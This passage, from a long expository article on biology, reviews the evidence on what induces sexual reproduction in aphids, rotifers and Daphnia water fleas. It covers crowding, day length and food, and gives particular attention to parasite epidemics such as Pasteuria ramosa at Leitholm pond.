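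Enemies have a similar effect. In 1999 Wolfgang Weisser and colleagues showed that pea aphids kept with ladybirds produced a larger share of winged offspring. Later work by Grit Kunert, Weisser and others traced part of this response to the alarm chemical that aphids release when attacked. The chemical makes aphids walk about and collide, and it seems to increase the number of winged offspring mainly when the aphids are in groups, so it may work by mimicking a crowd.

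The winged daughters are clones of their mothers, so an aphid lineage under attack spreads the same genotype to new plants without producing new genotypes.

Wings and sex in aphids are easy to confuse because they coincide in autumn. The bird cherry-oat aphid, for example, spends the summer on grasses and the winter as eggs on bird cherry trees. Long nights make it produce winged females, which fly to the trees and give birth to egg-laying females there, and winged males follow. In this case wings are part of the sexual cycle, but the season is still the trigger.

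Researchers normally keep aphids under long days so that they continue cloning. Experiments on crowding and predators under those conditions provide no evidence that crowding causes sex by itself, though they can't rule out that it slightly alters the response to long autumn nights. In listing what triggers sex in various species, Gerber and colleagues cite research on temperature for aphids, and on crowding only for water fleas and rotifers.

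### Rotifers and crowded water

In rotifers of the genus *Brachionus*, crowding alone is enough to trigger sex. A female in crowded water still makes eggs without males, but some of her daughters are sexual females, whose eggs have a single set of chromosomes. These eggs grow into males unless they are fertilised, in which case they become resting eggs that can lie dormant for years.

Biologists suspected for decades that the rotifers were responding to a chemical in the water. In 1963 John Gilbert found that a female kept alone in a small volume of water produced sexual daughters about as often as females kept together, so she could not have been responding to contact with others. In 1976 Hino and Hirano suppressed sex in a dense culture by changing the water frequently. But giving water from a crowded culture to an uncrowded female had never convincingly triggered sex. In the one published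 attempt, fewer than 1% of the offspring became sexual, although the same clone reached 70% in mass culture.

In *Induction of sexual reproduction in Brachionus plicatilis*, Stelzer and Snell (2003) put 1,000 rotifers into each of two 120-litre tanks, one clone per tank, and let them multiply. Every day they took water from both tanks, removed the rotifers, and filtered and centrifuged the water. They gave it to young females living alone in 25 millilitres each, and gave other females fresh water instead.

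None of the females in fresh water had a sexual daughter. Females in tank water began to have them on the second or third day, when the tanks were still sparsely populated. The difference from fresh water was statistically clear for both tanks from the sixth day. The share of sexual daughters peaked at about half of that in the tanks themselves. Stelzer and Snell suggest that it may have been lower because the chemical signal broke down or stuck to the filter, or because two days of exposure was too short for the full response. Snell and colleagues later traced the signal to a protein.

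In the tanks, sex began at only about 100 rotifers per litre. This low threshold explains why Gilbert's solitary females could induce themselves. One rotifer in a millilitre of water is equivalent to 1,000 per litre, while one in 25 millilitres is equivalent to only 40.

The two populations levelled off at 24,000 and 52,000 rotifers per litre, so sex began at less than half a percent of the density the water could support. When sex began, food was plentiful and the rotifers were multiplying about three and a half times a day. In both tanks, the share of sexual females fell again as growth stopped. Stelzer and Snell cite other experiments in which scarce food suppressed sex in rotifers.

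This is the opposite of what we would expect if rotifers had sex because they give up little by doing so when growth is slow, which is how Gerber and colleagues explain sex in crowded Finnish *Daphnia*. It doesn't look like a response to poor condition either. The rotifers may be responding in advance to crowding. Another possibility, raised by Stelzer and Snell, is that population density determines how likely a male and a female are to meet. Males are short-lived and find females by bumping into them, so below some density most sexual females would go unmated.

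Some lineages have lost the response. In a 2008 study of the freshwater species *Brachionus calyciflorus*, Stelzer exposed sexual and purely asexual strains to each other's water. Water from the asexual strains induced sex in the sexual strains, but nothing induced it in the asexual ones. They still release the signal but no longer respond to it. This gives them an advantage while conditions stay good, because they avoid the slower growth that comes with sex while inducing it in their competitors. However, they make no resting eggs, so they die out if the pond dries up.

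### Three triggers in *Daphnia magna*

Water fleas respond to the season, like aphids, and to crowding, like rotifers. In *Sexual reproduction in Daphnia magna requires three stimuli*, Kleiven, Larsson and Hobæk (1992) identify the stimuli as short days, scarce food, and chemicals that build up in the water when *Daphnia* are crowded. Stelzer and Snell summarise this research as showing that any one of the three can induce males, but resting eggs usually require all three at once.

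A combined trigger probably prevents harmful mistakes in timing. Days are as short in February as in October, food can run low for a week in June, and a crowd may soon thin out. All three together are a more reliable sign that the season is ending. Producing a few sons too early also does less harm than giving up whole clutches, which may be why a weaker signal is enough to trigger the production of males.

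Laboratories still use crowding, hunger and short days to make water fleas reproduce sexually. For *The expression of circadian clock genes in Daphnia magna diapause* (2020), researchers kept about 30 females in 800 millilitres of water, with 16 hours of light a day and as much food as they could eat, to produce asexual embryos. To get sexual embryos, they put more than 50 adults in the same volume, reduced the food and cut the light to eight hours.

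The combination isn't always required, though. In Gerber and colleagues' midwinter experiment, the females lived one to a tube, had food every day and differed only in day length. With six hours of light, 41 of 88 females made at least one sexual egg case, compared with one of 83 sisters and cousins from the same clones that had 18 hours. The short days did not change how soon the females first reproduced or the average size of their asexual clutches, so those that turned to sex did not seem to be in poor condition.

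Short days are not always necessary either. In *Adaptation to Environmental Variability Shapes Dormancy in Daphnia*, Porter, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) kept two related species under 16 hours of light a day for eight weeks while their populations grew, and still collected more than 12,000 egg cases.

### How a mother makes sons

The hormone that triggers male production in *Daphnia* is probably methyl farnesoate, which resembles the juvenile hormone of insects. If researchers add it to the water while a mother's eggs are maturing, she has sons, even if she is well fed and uncrowded. Insecticides that mimic juvenile hormone have the same effect. In the embryo, the gene *doublesex* then becomes active and directs male development. When Kato and colleagues (2011) silenced this gene in male embryos of *Daphnia magna*, the animals developed female features.

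Kenji Toyota and colleagues (2015) linked the hormone to the season by studying a strain of *Daphnia pulex* in which day length alone determines the sex of a brood. Mothers have daughters under 14 hours of light a day and sons under ten. Drugs that block certain receptors on nerve cells reduced the number of sons under short days, which suggests the day-length signal passes through the nervous system before the hormone acts.

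This hormonal route accounts for the production of males but not of sexual eggs. Clones of *Daphnia magna* vary in how readily they make males and, independently, in how readily they make sexual eggs. Melatonin, which many animals produce at night, may influence sexual egg production. In *Longevity of Daphnia and the attenuation of stress responses by melatonin*, crowded *Daphnia pulex* made fewer resting eggs when they received melatonin, and some of their asexual clutches were larger. The effect on resting eggs was clear only in the second sexual brood, so the evidence is fairly weak.

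Since males take about ten days to mature at 20°C, mothers have to produce them before most females make sexual eggs. In *Daphnia females adjust sex allocation in response to current sex ratio*, Booksmythe, Gerber and colleagues (2018) tested whether mothers respond only to crowding or also to the number of males already present. In the Finnish rock pools, females were more likely to have sons where density was high and where there were already many males. At first glance, males seem to encourage mothers to produce more males.

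In an experiment, Booksmythe and colleagues stocked buckets of pool water with 25 to 100 *Daphnia*, of which between none and three-quarters were male, and determined the sex of the young after two weeks. More crowding led to more sons, but this effect was weaker when more of the crowd were male, the opposite of the pattern in the pools. That pattern probably arose because conditions that favour sons had persisted long enough for males to accumulate. Field surveys, including surveys of disease, can therefore show an association that runs in the opposite direction to the effect.

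### Clones respond differently

*Daphnia* clones inherit very different responses to the same triggers. *Coexisting overwintering strategies in Daphnia pulex* (Lampert, Lampert and Larsson, 2012) compared clones descended from females that had spent the winter swimming with clones hatched from resting eggs. Under short days, some clones had no sons, while in others more than 40% of the offspring were male. *Differentiation in sex investment by clones and populations of Daphnia* reports substantial genetic differences, both between lakes and between clones, in how readily *Daphnia* have sex.

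Some of these differences fit the animals' habitats. *Daphnia obtusa* typically lives in pools that soon dry up, while *Daphnia pulex* also lives in permanent ponds and lakes. Porter and colleagues collected both species from sites across England and grew 28 clones in tanks of up to 16 litres, with the same temperature, day length and food. The two species reached similar densities, but *D. obtusa* produced more males and more egg cases. Clones within each species also differed in how many males and egg cases they produced, but not consistently in population density, so differences in crowding are unlikely to explain the result.

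This response makes sense for *D. obtusa* because its pools can dry up in any dry spell with little warning, and day length is a poor predictor of rain. A lineage that makes some resting eggs throughout the season grows more slowly, but it will have some whenever the pool dries.

Bruijning, De Meester and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Individual Performance to Density‐Dependent Population Dynamics to Understand Temperature‐Mediated Genotype Coexistence*, grew six *Daphnia magna* genotypes from Belgium and six from Norway, alone and in pairs, in 114 small aquaria at 14°C to 26°C. They let the populations grow for four weeks without thinning them. Sons became more common as density rose, and whether Norwegian or Belgian mothers had more of them depended on the temperature.

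In warm water the southern genotypes tended to displace the northern ones, and in a model built from the individual measurements, these differences in sex ratio were one of the reasons. Bruijning and colleagues removed any sexual eggs from the aquaria, so sons contributed nothing to the next generation. The experiment in effect measured how much a clone loses by preparing for winter when no winter follows.

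Inherited differences like these can mislead anyone who counts sexual females in a diseased pond, as the susceptible, sex-prone clones in Scotland showed. They also mean that a result from one clone may not hold for another. For *The limits of stress-tolerance for zooplankton resting stages in freshwater ponds*, Santos and Ebert (2023) needed resting eggs from 44 genotypes of *Daphnia magna*. Because short days and high density induce resting eggs only in certain genotypes, they kept all 44 under two combinations of temperature and day length for a year.

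### Does hunger induce sex because hungry animals are unfit?

The theory of fitness-associated sex predicts that animals in poor condition have more sex. One can also argue the opposite, that only well-fed animals have the resources for it. Lever, Drapes and colleagues (2021) tested these predictions against each other in *Condition-dependent sexual reproduction is driven by benefits, not costs of sex*. They chose genotypes of *Daphnia carinata*, a species common in Australia, that differed in how much they invested in sex. They varied the food supply and accounted for day length, which is itself a seasonal trigger.

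In this species, less food and longer days both led to more sexual eggs and more investment in sons relative to daughters. The strength of the response to day length depended on how much food the animals had. Having sex in response to long days rather than short ones would make sense in places where the dangerous season is a dry summer. The effect of food matches the prediction of fitness-associated sex and contradicts the idea that only well-fed animals have enough resources for sex.

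Genotypes that had more asexual offspring also made more males but fewer sexual eggs. Males hatch from ordinary asexual eggs, so genotypes with large clutches may make more of them simply because they have more eggs. Sexual clutches take the place of asexual ones, which may explain why genotypes that made more sexual eggs had fewer asexual offspring.

If the number of asexual offspring roughly measures fitness, then sexual eggs follow the pattern that fitness-associated sex predicts across genotypes, and males follow the opposite one. But the result for eggs is weak evidence, because sex itself reduces the number of asexual offspring, so a genotype may look unfit because it has a lot of sex. Avoiding this problem would require measuring how well each genotype grows when none of its members are having sex, and then seeing which genotypes switch first.

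Lever and colleagues conclude that how much *Daphnia* invest in sex depends largely on its benefits, which vary with circumstances, and that the immediate loss of asexual offspring does not limit this investment. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the benefit is new gene combinations or dormancy. An experiment that makes every genotype hungry can't show whether sex helps genes leave poor genotypes.

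Booksmythe and colleagues isolated 1,614 females carrying asexual clutches from the rock pools, counted their young, and noted whether each mother then began to form a sexual egg case. About 14% did. Overall, mothers with small clutches were more likely to do so, which fits the idea that poor conditions promote sex. But among females from the same pool on the same day, those with relatively large clutches were more likely to form one.

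The abandon-ship mechanism would produce the opposite pattern. The evidence isn't decisive, because older and larger females have larger clutches regardless of their genes. Still, sex in these pools seems to increase when conditions are poor for everyone, and it doesn't seem to be concentrated in the females doing worst.

### Forecasts and damage

How far ahead an animal needs to respond depends on how long it takes to produce a resting egg.

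| Animal | Relation of the egg to the female that first responds | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Brachionus plicatilis* | Grandchild | Three days at 25°C |
| *Daphnia magna* | Child, if males are already present | Ten days or more at 20°C, including time for males to mature |
| Pea aphid | Great-grandchild | More than a month in autumn |

The aphid has the longest delay and responds to the most reliable cue, since night length follows the calendar exactly. Its response doesn't require conditions to have worsened. The rotifer's delay is only a few days, but at the growth rate in Stelzer and Snell's tanks, 100 rotifers per litre can become more than 4,000 in three days, so even a rotifer has to start responding while the population is sparse. Crowding is a less reliable cue than night length because a population may stop growing for other reasons, but at this density crowding isn't harmful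 either.

*Daphnia* respond both to cues that only predict worse conditions, such as the short days in Gerber and colleagues' experiment, and to signs that conditions have already deteriorated, such as hunger. A hungry mother has fewer offspring, but *Daphnia* start reproducing sexually before they are starving. In most samples from the rock pools, some females carried sexual eggs once the average female was producing fewer than about 11.5 asexual offspring, which is close to the average clutch of about 12 in those pools.

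Hunger can also help predict future conditions, if a shortage now tends to mean a worse one later. *Maternal effects in the model system Daphnia* (Agrelius and Dudycha, 2025) describes an experiment in which *Daphnia pulex* switched to producing resting eggs when their food supply differed from their mothers'. This suggests that the animals respond to change and not only to scarcity. If each generation only compared its food with its own needs, it could not distinguish a pond where food is always scarce from one where food is becoming scarcer.

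Unlike aphids, *Daphnia* sometimes switch to sexual reproduction when predators are near. In one experiment, *Daphnia magna* made resting eggs only when the water contained both the smell of fish and chemicals from injured *Daphnia*. The chemicals from injured animals signal danger to females that are still unharmed. Decaestecker and colleagues argue that the purpose of sex in such cases is to produce dormant eggs, not varied offspring.

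Gerber and colleagues argue that eggs produced in response to crowding hatch too late for varied offspring to help, and hatching rates support this. Porter and colleagues kept egg cases for a month in the same warm, bright conditions in which the mothers had produced them, and only 51 of 16,745 *D. obtusa* embryos and 10 of 1,296 *D. pulex* embryos hatched.

Day length, crowding and food shortage affect a whole population at once. A parasite can infect one female but not her sister, so infection is a better test of whether an animal's own condition prompts sex.

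## Daphnia magna and a bacterium that sterilises it

Much of the evidence on whether infection makes water fleas have sex comes from one bacterium, *Pasteuria ramosa*, and one small farm pond at Leitholm in the Scottish Borders. The bacterium sterilises *Daphnia magna* and eventually kills it, and it causes an epidemic in the pond every summer. Experiments with *Daphnia* from this pond suggest that exposure to the bacterium does not make them switch to sex, though some clones may have more sons when their neighbours are infected. The evidence is better that sex tends to come before the epidemic and that it is advantageous the following year.

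### Why an infected female may be too late

*Daphnia* swallow *Pasteuria* spores while filtering water or feeding on the mud at the bottom. According to *Out of the ‘host’ box*, the bacterium attaches to the gullet and takes 12 to 36 hours to get through its lining. After about eight days it is visible under a microscope. Between 10 and 20 days after infection, the host changes colour, stops making eggs and often grows unusually large. It then fills with spores, sometimes several million, which escape into the pond only after it dies. *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic* reports that infected animals die after 30 to 60 days, apparently without exception.

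The bacterium stops the production of both sexual and asexual eggs. *Assessment of parasite virulence in a natural population of a planktonic crustacean* (Savola and Ebert, 2019) reviews laboratory experiments in which females infected as juveniles lost 90 to 100% of the offspring they would otherwise have had, while those infected as adults lost 80 to 90%.

Savola and Ebert also caught 309 females in a Swiss lake, the Aegelsee, in early June 2015. None of the 15 visibly infected females carried any eggs. Of the 294 that looked healthy, 17 carried asexual eggs and ten carried resting eggs. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because so few healthy females were breeding that a group of 15 would probably have included only one or two with eggs. But when Savola and Ebert brought the animals into the laboratory and fed them well, the healthy females began breeding again and the castrated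 ones did not.

An infected female has a little time before the bacterium sterilises her. Savola and Ebert kept each animal alone in clean water, and over three weeks the share with visible infections rose from 5% to about 40%, so many females that looked healthy in the lake were already infected. Vale and Little (2012), in *Fecundity compensation and tolerance to a sterilizing pathogen in Daphnia*, report that *Pasteuria* usually sterilises its host after one or two clutches, although some infected females never breed. They infected six clones from Leitholm and found that in four of them, infected females had on average 1 to 3.5 more young in their first clutch than healthy females did. *Daphnia* can therefore change how they reproduce between infection and sterilisation, but the change Vale and Little measured was a larger first clutch, not a switch to sex.

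A female would find it hard to use this time for sex. A sexual clutch holds at most two eggs, so if it is her last, she gives up a whole clutch of clones for it. She also needs a mate, and if there are no males in the pond, any sons she has will take about ten days to mature, by which time she may be sterile. Her sons could still mate with other females and carry her genes into resting eggs, so having sons is the more practical response for a female that is already infected. *Out of the 'host' box* mentions that some infected females start breeding again late in the infection, but these clutches are clonal.

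A female that responds to signs of a coming epidemic avoids these problems. She could use day length, crowding, or some sign that her neighbours are infected. An animal might therefore have responded before it became sterile, or even before it was infected, so the absence of sex among castrated animals is poor evidence against infection-induced sex.

### Exposing 86 clones to spores

In the summer of 2000, the epidemic at Leitholm infected up to about 30% of the females. Mitchell and colleagues collected about 50 females in August, half of them visibly infected, and another 50 in October, after the epidemic had ended. They cured the infected females with an antibiotic so that they could breed, and tested 86 clones in total.

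The researchers kept each clone in standard conditions for two generations so that the mothers' experiences in the pond would not affect the results. Then they put newborn females into jars, ten to a jar, with 0, 1,000 or 86,000 spores. After a week they moved the animals to clean water, and on day 20 they recorded which were infected and which were carrying eggs.

| Spores per jar | Infected | Able to reproduce | Share of those able to reproduce that carried sexual eggs |
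|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 89% | 19% |
| 86,000 | 77% | 17% | 19% |

Exposure to the bacterium greatly reduced the total amount of sex because it left few females able to reproduce. About 19 of every 100 females carried sexual eggs in the jars without spores, compared with about three in the jars with the most spores. Among the females that did reproduce, exposure had no detectable effect on the share carrying sexual eggs.

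The last column of the table describes only the females that could still reproduce. At the high dose, most of these had probably escaped infection, so the result is good evidence that contact with spores doesn't make healthy *Daphnia* have sex. It is weaker evidence about infected females, because one that made a sexual clutch in the second week and then became sterile would have been counted as barren on day 20. Mitchell and colleagues also did not count sons. At the high dose, the margin of error runs from 16% to 22%, which rules out a large increase in sex but not a small one.

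The more easily infected clones also made more sexual eggs. Across 85 clones, the correlation between susceptibility and sexual egg production was 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is weak, as susceptibility accounts for only about 7% of the variation in sexual egg production between clones. The correlation was 0.29 when Mitchell and colleagues left out the high-dose jars and counted sexual eggs only in animals exposed to few spores or none.

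Nearly all the *Daphnia* behind the second figure were healthy, so illness can't explain why the susceptible clones had more sex.

The 85 clones may also be weaker evidence for the association than 85 unrelated clones would be. Protein markers showed that about half of them belonged to one common type, which was both less easily infected and less sexual than the rarer types. The difference between this type and the rest accounted for all the detectable inherited variation in infection. If the clones of the common type are close relatives, they may have inherited both traits from the same ancestors, and the traits may be otherwise unrelated.

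Mitchell and colleagues suggest that timing connects them, because clones that make resting eggs early avoid the epidemic and so avoid selection for resistance.

### Sex came before the epidemic

Duncan and colleagues looked for this pattern at Leitholm in 2003, sampling once or twice a month from April to December. Males, and females carrying resting eggs, were most common in May and June. Infection reached 100% in July, and *Daphnia* became scarce.

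Most of the sex came before most of the infections, so infection can't have triggered most of it. But the second of two bouts of sex came just as the first infected animals appeared, so Duncan and colleagues did not rule out that the parasite had helped to induce the second bout. The pond was also crowded by then, however, and crowding is one of the usual triggers for sex in *Daphnia*.

Duncan and colleagues then compared the susceptibility of 96 clones from three groups of females: those carrying resting eggs in May or June, those reproducing asexually at the same time, and those collected in November, after the epidemic. All the animals tested were descendants raised in the laboratory, where they reproduced asexually. The researchers exposed them to a large dose of spores and measured susceptibility in three ways. The P-values in the table are the probability of finding a difference at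 least this large if the groups did not really differ.

| Measure after exposure | Sexual compared with asexual females, before the epidemic | Clones from before compared with after the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Spores per host | More in sexual females' clones (P = 0.044) | More before (P < 0.0001) |
| Share infected | No significant difference (P = 0.16) | Higher before (P < 0.001) |
| Number of offspring | No significant difference (P = 0.092) | No significant difference (P = 0.085) |

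The right-hand column is strong evidence that the epidemic removed susceptible clones. Mitchell and colleagues found no such change in 2000, perhaps because that epidemic was much smaller. The summer of 2003 was one of the hottest on record in Europe, and *Pasteuria* does well in warm water.

The evidence that sexual females were more susceptible is much weaker. Three measures gave three chances of finding a difference, and only one produced a P-value just below 0.05. Duncan and colleagues had predicted the direction of all three differences, and all three went that way. Tests that took this into account would halve the P-values, to 0.022, 0.08 and 0.046. But the measures aren't independent, because a *Daphnia* full of bacteria has fewer young. The details also don't quite match those from 2000, when the more sexual clones became infected more often. In 2003 the clearest difference was in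 how well the bacterium grew once inside.

Duncan and colleagues may have underestimated a real difference between sexual and asexual clones. They classified each clone by how a single female was reproducing on the day they caught her, so a clone that often had sex could have ended up in the asexual group.

In a separate experiment without the bacterium, all three groups averaged 40 to 42 offspring. This counts against the idea that the sexual females' clones have more sex because their genes are generally poor, if the number of offspring under easy lab conditions is a fair measure of genetic quality.

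Duncan and colleagues also suggest a more direct link between resting eggs and disease. The case around the eggs is dark because it contains melanin, a pigment also used in the immune defences of crustaceans and insects. Some clones may be inclined to put more melanin into egg cases, leaving less for fighting bacteria. Nobody had tested this. The animals in the infection experiment weren't making egg cases, so the link would have to involve inherited differences in how *Daphnia* use melanin.

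### Water from infected crowds

To find out whether the parasite could have helped to trigger the June bout of sex, Duncan, Hall and Little (2009), in *Parasitism and environmental sex determination in Daphnia*, exposed healthy females to signs of an epidemic. They used seven Leitholm clones, all founded by females that had been carrying resting eggs when caught. They kept groups of five sisters for 30 days in one of four kinds of water:

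- ordinary water
- ordinary water with spores, too few to infect anyone
- water from jars crowded with healthy *Daphnia*
- water from equally crowded jars in which about 62% of the *Daphnia* were infected

The spores alone had no effect on sex. Water from either kind of crowd led to more resting eggs, as expected from earlier work on crowding, but water from the healthy crowds had the larger effect. If *Daphnia* responded to infected neighbours by making more resting eggs than crowding alone would cause, water from the infected crowds should have had the larger effect.

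The results for sons were more mixed. Two of the seven clones had a larger share of sons in water from infected crowds. Another had more sons in water from healthy crowds, and the other four did not clearly respond to either.

This is the best evidence from Leitholm that disease can influence sex, though the disease was in neighbouring *Daphnia*. Duncan, Hall and Little had filtered spores out of the water, so the two clones were probably responding to something dissolved in it. *Daphnia* can detect chemicals from fish, so they can plausibly also detect chemicals from sick *Daphnia*. But infected *Daphnia* grow larger than healthy ones, which may have changed how crowded the water seemed. This wouldn't easily explain why one clone responded only to the healthy crowd, unless clones differ in how they react to the size of their neighbours.

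The researchers chose clones known to reproduce sexually often, so the results may not apply to most *Daphnia* in the pond. Because they tested only seven clones, the experiment would also need to be repeated to show that the two responsive ones differ from the rest.

It is also unclear whether having more sons would help. The clones that had more sons were not the ones that made more resting eggs. A son has to grow up and find a receptive female before the epidemic sterilises her. Duncan, Hall and Little point out that the benefit depends on how quickly males can do this relative to the spread of the disease, but they did not measure that.

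### Sons of infected mothers

Another parasite, *Octosporea bayeri*, infects *Daphnia magna* in rock pools along the Baltic coast. It is a microsporidium, a single-celled relative of fungi, and it shortens its host's life and reduces the number of young without sterilising it. In laboratory and field experiments, Roth, Ebert and colleagues (2008), in *Male-biased sex-ratio distortion caused by Octosporea bayeri*, found that infected mothers themselves had a higher proportion of sons than uninfected ones. The infected mothers' sons were fertile, although later in life they made less sperm than healthy males.

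Producing sons may benefit an infected mother because males are unlikely to pass the parasite to their young. The parasite can spread through the water, but it also passes from a mother to her offspring. According to *The Genotype Specific Competitive Ability Does Not Correlate with Infection*, it gets into resting eggs very efficiently, so an infected female cannot escape it by making them. If her son mates with a healthy female, however, she can have uninfected grandchildren.

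That would be a reason for infected animals to invest in sex even if shuffling genes didn't benefit them. It resembles the abandon-ship mechanism, except that the mother's genes would be leaving an infected line of descent rather than a poor set of genes.

But the extra sons might benefit the parasite instead. Roth and colleagues found that sons contained more spores than their sisters, even though they were smaller and died younger. A parasite that spreads mainly through water might do better in males, so it could have evolved to make its host produce them. The extra sons could also be a side effect of illness that benefits neither host nor parasite. A higher proportion of sons is therefore not enough to show that *Daphnia* have evolved to respond to infection by reproducing sexually. *Pasteuria* also may not have the same effect, because it doesn't pass from mother to offspring and a resting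 egg escapes it.

### How early dormancy shelters susceptible clones

Resting eggs made before an epidemic can preserve susceptibility in a pond. Suppose half the clones make their resting eggs in May and half in September, half of each group is susceptible, and sexual offspring are as resistant as their parents. An epidemic in July wipes out 90% of the susceptible clones and none of the resistant ones. Half of the May eggs are still susceptible because they were already in the mud, but only about 9% of the September eggs are. If both groups contribute equally to the next spring's population, about 30% of the hatchlings are susceptible, compared with 9% if every clone had waited until September.

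If this goes on for years, the clones that have sex in May will be more susceptible than those that have sex in September, even though infection never caused any animal to have sex. The association can last because females ready to mate in May meet males present in May, so the two groups seldom interbreed. This could produce the correlation that Mitchell and colleagues found.

Susceptible clones can also come back without early dormancy. Ameline, Voegtli and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic slippage after sex maintains diversity for parasite resistance*, followed the *Daphnia* of the Aegelsee for eight years, testing about 4,000 clones against up to five strains of *Pasteuria*. Every summer the epidemic infected between 70% and nearly all of the females, and resistance rose. The share of clones resistant to one local strain went from about 49% to 96% within two months, but returned to its starting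 level every spring.

To see where the susceptible hatchlings came from, Ameline and colleagues placed traps on the lake bed to catch resting eggs as they sank. They emptied the traps about once a month over three seasons and hatched the eggs the following spring. Eggs from late summer produced about the same mix of resistant and susceptible animals as eggs from spring, even though nearly all the adults were resistant by late summer. If early dormancy were the whole explanation, the late-summer eggs should have hatched into resistant animals.

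Resistant parents can have susceptible young because sex splits up the gene combinations that made the parents resistant. In the simplest case, one copy of a gene variant protects its carrier. If two resistant parents each have only one protective copy, a quarter of their young will inherit none. In the Aegelsee, several genes affect resistance, and the effect of one can depend on another. A genetic model that accounts for this partly predicts the hatchlings that Ameline and colleagues observed.

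The Aegelsee *Daphnia* also made resting eggs through most of the season, before and after the main rise in resistance. So the timing at Leitholm in 2003, when nobody found resting eggs after the epidemic began, doesn't hold for all *Daphnia* that live with this bacterium. Early dormancy can explain the link between sex and susceptibility at Leitholm, but nobody has ruled out that gene shuffling also brings back susceptible animals there each year.

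### Next year's bacteria

Ameline and colleagues tested the Aegelsee *Daphnia* against the same few bacterial strains throughout, whereas a hatchling in a pond faces whatever bacteria are there when it hatches. Sex looked harmful in those tests because resistant parents had less resistant offspring. Auld and colleagues tested sexual and asexual offspring from Leitholm against bacteria from two different years.

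The mothers and the first batch of bacteria came from the pond in June 2013, and the second batch a year later. Resting eggs from 21 of the mothers hatched, giving 21 families, each with one asexual clone and one or two clones founded by sexual daughters. Auld and colleagues exposed every clone to each year's spores, using eight jars of eight animals for each combination of clone and year.

The sexual and asexual offspring did not differ significantly when exposed to the bacteria from 2013, but the bacteria from 2014 infected 46% of the asexual offspring and 15% of the sexual ones.

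The bacteria had changed during the year. A clone's resistance to the 2013 bacteria did not predict its resistance to the 2014 bacteria. The Red Queen hypothesis requires parasites to change in this way. Its simplest version also predicts that parasites should become better at infecting last year's clones, but the 2014 bacteria infected the asexual offspring no more often overall than the 2013 bacteria did. The 2014 bacteria did grow about 48% better in the asexual offspring they infected.

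If infection always caused sterility and nothing else differed, 85 of every 100 sexual offspring could breed after exposure to the 2014 bacteria, compared with 54 of every 100 asexual offspring. This advantage of about 1.6 to one is smaller than the twofold disadvantage of sex, but *Daphnia* reproduce sexually only occasionally, and the descendants of a resistant daughter keep her genes through a whole season of cloning. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because it depends on the number of spores in the jars.

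In an ordinary pond, these two kinds of offspring wouldn't compete, because the asexual ones usually die before the sexual ones hatch. The experiment shows what might happen if *D. magna* could make asexual eggs that survived the winter, as some lineages of other *Daphnia* species do. Such eggs would carry last year's genotypes into a pond with this year's bacteria. That may be part of why lineages with asexual resting eggs haven't taken over everywhere.

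It is less clear whether the same thing happens in the Aegelsee, where resistance to one local strain rose summer after summer. This suggests that the bacteria selected for much the same hosts each year. If so, new gene combinations would help less there than at Leitholm. But Ameline and colleagues did not compare sexual and asexual offspring against the next year's bacteria, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

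The mothers in the Leitholm experiment looked healthy when Auld and colleagues caught them, so sex can help offspring against the next year's parasites even if their mothers were not ill.

### Early sex and the next epidemic

Sex before an epidemic also affects the population's genetic diversity the following year, which in turn affects how badly it suffers. Auld, Brand and Bussière (2023), in *The timings of host diapause and epidemic progression mediate host genetic diversity*, studied this in 20 outdoor tanks, each holding 1,000 litres. In April 2015 they gave every tank the same 12 clones from Leitholm and the same mixture of *Pasteuria* spores. They counted infected animals and females with resting eggs every week for four seasons, which gave 80 epidemics to compare. Each May from the second year on, they also measured the genetic diversity in each tank.

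For each tank and year, they estimated the dates by which half of the season's infections and half of its sexual reproduction had occurred. Both dates varied widely among tanks, even though the tanks had started out identical. Where sex was early relative to the epidemic, the population tended to be more diverse the next year. More diverse populations had smaller epidemics, plausibly because a *Daphnia* clone is either fully resistant or fully susceptible to a given strain of *Pasteuria*, so a strain that infects one clone may be unable to infect others nearby.

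The timing of sex had a small effect on the next epidemic. Auld, Brand and Bussière measured effects in standard deviations, which describe how much something typically varies between tanks or years. Sex one standard deviation earlier was associated with about 0.27 standard deviations more diversity, and one standard deviation more diversity was associated with an epidemic about 0.36 standard deviations smaller. Multiplying the two suggests that sex one standard deviation earlier reduced the next epidemic by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

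The total amount of sex did not predict diversity once timing was taken into account. Auld, Brand and Bussière conclude that getting offspring into the mud before the epidemic matters more than the amount of gene shuffling. This is probably right, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Tanks with a lot of sex also tended to have it early, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and a statistical model that included both fitted the data almost as well as one with timing alone. The researchers also did not control when the animals had sex. They stirred half the tanks every week to see whether disturbance would change the timing, but it had no clear effect. So some other difference between the tanks might have led to both early sex and high diversity.

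Castration probably explains much of the effect of the epidemic's timing. An early epidemic sterilises many females before they make any resting eggs, so fewer clones contribute to the next year's population. A clone that turned to sex only after infection would have been among the most likely to leave no resting eggs.

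## Disease epidemics in lake populations of Daphnia dentifera

*Daphnia dentifera*, a water flea common in lakes of the American Midwest, produces a larger share of sons during epidemics of the fungus *Metschnikowia bicuspidata*. Hite and colleagues found this pattern in lakes, in enclosures and in the laboratory. It is some of the best evidence that infection itself shifts *Daphnia* towards sexual reproduction. However, none of their experimental animals made resting eggs, and in a survey of Michigan lakes, crowding predicted sexual reproduction much better than disease did.

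### A fungus that does not specialise

*Daphnia* swallow the spores of the fungus while filtering algae. According to *Partitioning variance in immune traits in a zooplankton host—Fungal parasite system*, infection begins when a spore pierces the gut and enters the body cavity, where the immune system can destroy it at an early stage. If the spore survives, the fungus fills the host with new spores, which escape when the host dies. Infected females have fewer young, but unlike *Pasteuria*, the fungus doesn't sterilise them, so they have more time to change how they reproduce.

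Unlike *Pasteuria*, this fungus doesn't seem to specialise in particular host genotypes, which the Red Queen hypothesis requires of parasites. Hite and colleagues (2017) report in an appendix that its strains do not appear to differ genetically in infectiousness, that artificial selection has failed to change it, and that it is no better at infecting *Daphnia* from its own lake than from others. A mother therefore can't protect her offspring from it just by giving them rare genotypes.

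This makes the fungus a useful test. If its epidemics still lead to more sex, the stress of being ill is a likely reason, though the abandon-ship mechanism could still apply because *Daphnia* genotypes differ in how easily the fungus infects them.

Red Queen dynamics could still have contributed in the past. *D. dentifera* also catches *Pasteuria*, which does specialise. A general tendency to have sons when ill could have evolved in response to specialised parasites, and the fungus might now trigger it too.

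### Epidemics in 32 Indiana lakes

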